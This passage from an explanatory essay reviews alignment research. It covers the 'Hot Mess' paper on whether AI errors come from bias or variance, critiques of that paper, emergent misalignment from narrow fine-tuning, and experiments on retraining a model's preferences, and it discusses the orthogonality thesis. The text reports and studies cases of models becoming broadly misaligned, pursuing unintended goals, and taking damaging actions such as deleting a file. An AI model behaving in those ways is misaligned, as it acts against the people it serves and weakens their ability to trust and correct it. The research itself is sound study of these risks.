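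Hägele and colleagues gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Qwen3 family science questions, general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance between attempts. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were much less consistent.

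As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. Their errors tended to become less consistent on the hardest questions, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on general knowledge questions, but Llama 3 models didn't.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They learned the correct target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long sequence of steps. This is evidence about how well systems pursue a goal, but all the networks had the same target, so it can't show whether more capable systems acquire different goals.

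The share of variance can rise even if an agent's goal never changes. In this example, the agent chooses among three actions by the exponential policy, and the first action is correct. The table applies one of the paper's methods, which uses squared differences between probabilities, to an agent that wants the correct action and one that wants the second action.

| β | Variance's share of error if the agent wants the correct action | Variance's share if it wants a wrong one |
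|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 68% | 37% |
| 3 | 93% | 9% |

As β rises, the agent with the right goal makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain are increasingly random. By this measure it becomes less coherent, even though it pursues the same goal more effectively. The agent with the wrong goal becomes more coherent. The measure can therefore help detect a wrong goal, but a rising share of variance doesn't show that a system is losing its goal.

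Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will be more likely to cause accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. They say that the objectives in their tasks were not meaningfully wrong, and they expect that if developers do train a model on a wrong objective, the resulting bias would come to dominate as the model improves. Their results therefore give little reassurance about models trained on the wrong objective.

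*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a related objection. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent but would hardly ever make a mistake of any size, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that such a model would put people in a much better position, and that measured trends in errors are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. He is right that a tiny bias is good news if the target is what people want. But bias is the distance from a target the researchers chose, and a model can be very close to that target and still have goals the task never tests.

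*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion, because the main experiment sorts questions by how long the models reasoned about them. Comparing attempts at the same question partly addresses this, but the researchers didn't control how long each attempt took. A model that happens to start badly may reason longer and answer less predictably. Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that at least three mechanisms could produce inconsistent errors, each with a different remedy. For instance, averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to their number, but averaging can't undo an agent's deletion of a file.

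### Changing values by further training

Researchers can also change a model's values directly and see how the rest of its behaviour changes. One way is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues, whom Zhou and Ackerman cite, found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is evidence against the idea that each of a model's values is a separate part that developers can adjust without affecting the others.

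Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment was much worse on some test questions than on others. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also shifted this activity in similar ways for the training examples and the unrelated test questions. The researchers tried different learning schedules for one narrow task, but found no strong case in which the model learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned.

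If a model gives bad answers after further training but can still program and reason as well as before, this supports independence, because its values have changed while its capability stayed the same. If the training also damaged its skills, some of the bad answers may be mistakes rather than signs of changed values. A researcher would need to test the same model's skills and values before and after training to distinguish the two cases.

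Mazeika and colleagues deliberately changed a model's preferences. They had a larger model play the members of a citizens' assembly, using profiles from United States census data, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's votes. To protect its other abilities, they penalised changes in its internal activity on ordinary text. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. When answering freely, it named its top-ranked option 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent before the training. This fairly small drop suggests that training can replace a model's stated preferences without greatly disrupting how it uses them.

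### What a correlation can refute

Imagine a town where one school has taught all the gardeners. The school mostly grows tomatoes, and the gardeners who stay longest become the most skilled and the fondest of tomatoes. A survey of the town would find that more skilled gardeners tend to like tomatoes more. This would refute the claim that skill is uncorrelated with what the town's gardeners typically want. It wouldn't show that a skilled gardener can't prefer beans, or even that skill causes the preference for tomatoes, since years at the school could cause both.

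Developers train language models on overlapping text and use similar methods to turn them into assistants, and the most capable models have often had the most training of both kinds. The 23 models that Mazeika and colleagues studied are therefore not independent tests of how capability affects goals. The agents in Qian's populations, which converged on the same goals, were even less independent because they all used the same model.

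Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist, so a strong correlation between capability and goals among systems built by one family of methods can't refute it, however many models the correlation covers. Such a correlation can refute a claim about what tends to happen, such as the claim that capable models trained by current methods are no more alike in their stated preferences than weak ones.

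A single example is enough to show that something is possible. An agent that plays CoinRun skilfully but ignores the coin shows that skill at the game doesn't require the intended goal. In another of Mazeika and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.3 70B answered as different American politicians. Its rankings as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its rankings as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its rankings as Donald Trump. The model can therefore produce very different rankings with the same knowledge. But playing a role isn't the same as having a goal, and examples from today's models can't establish what is possible for a superintelligence.

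Researchers could separate the effects of capability and training by training models of four sizes on each of five conflicting goals, using otherwise identical methods. If greater capability makes goals converge, the largest models should have more similar goals than the smallest, despite their conflicting training. If the goals differ as much at every size, convergence among commercial models probably comes from their shared training. If training on some goals repeatedly fails to produce a capable model, that would be evidence against Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis.
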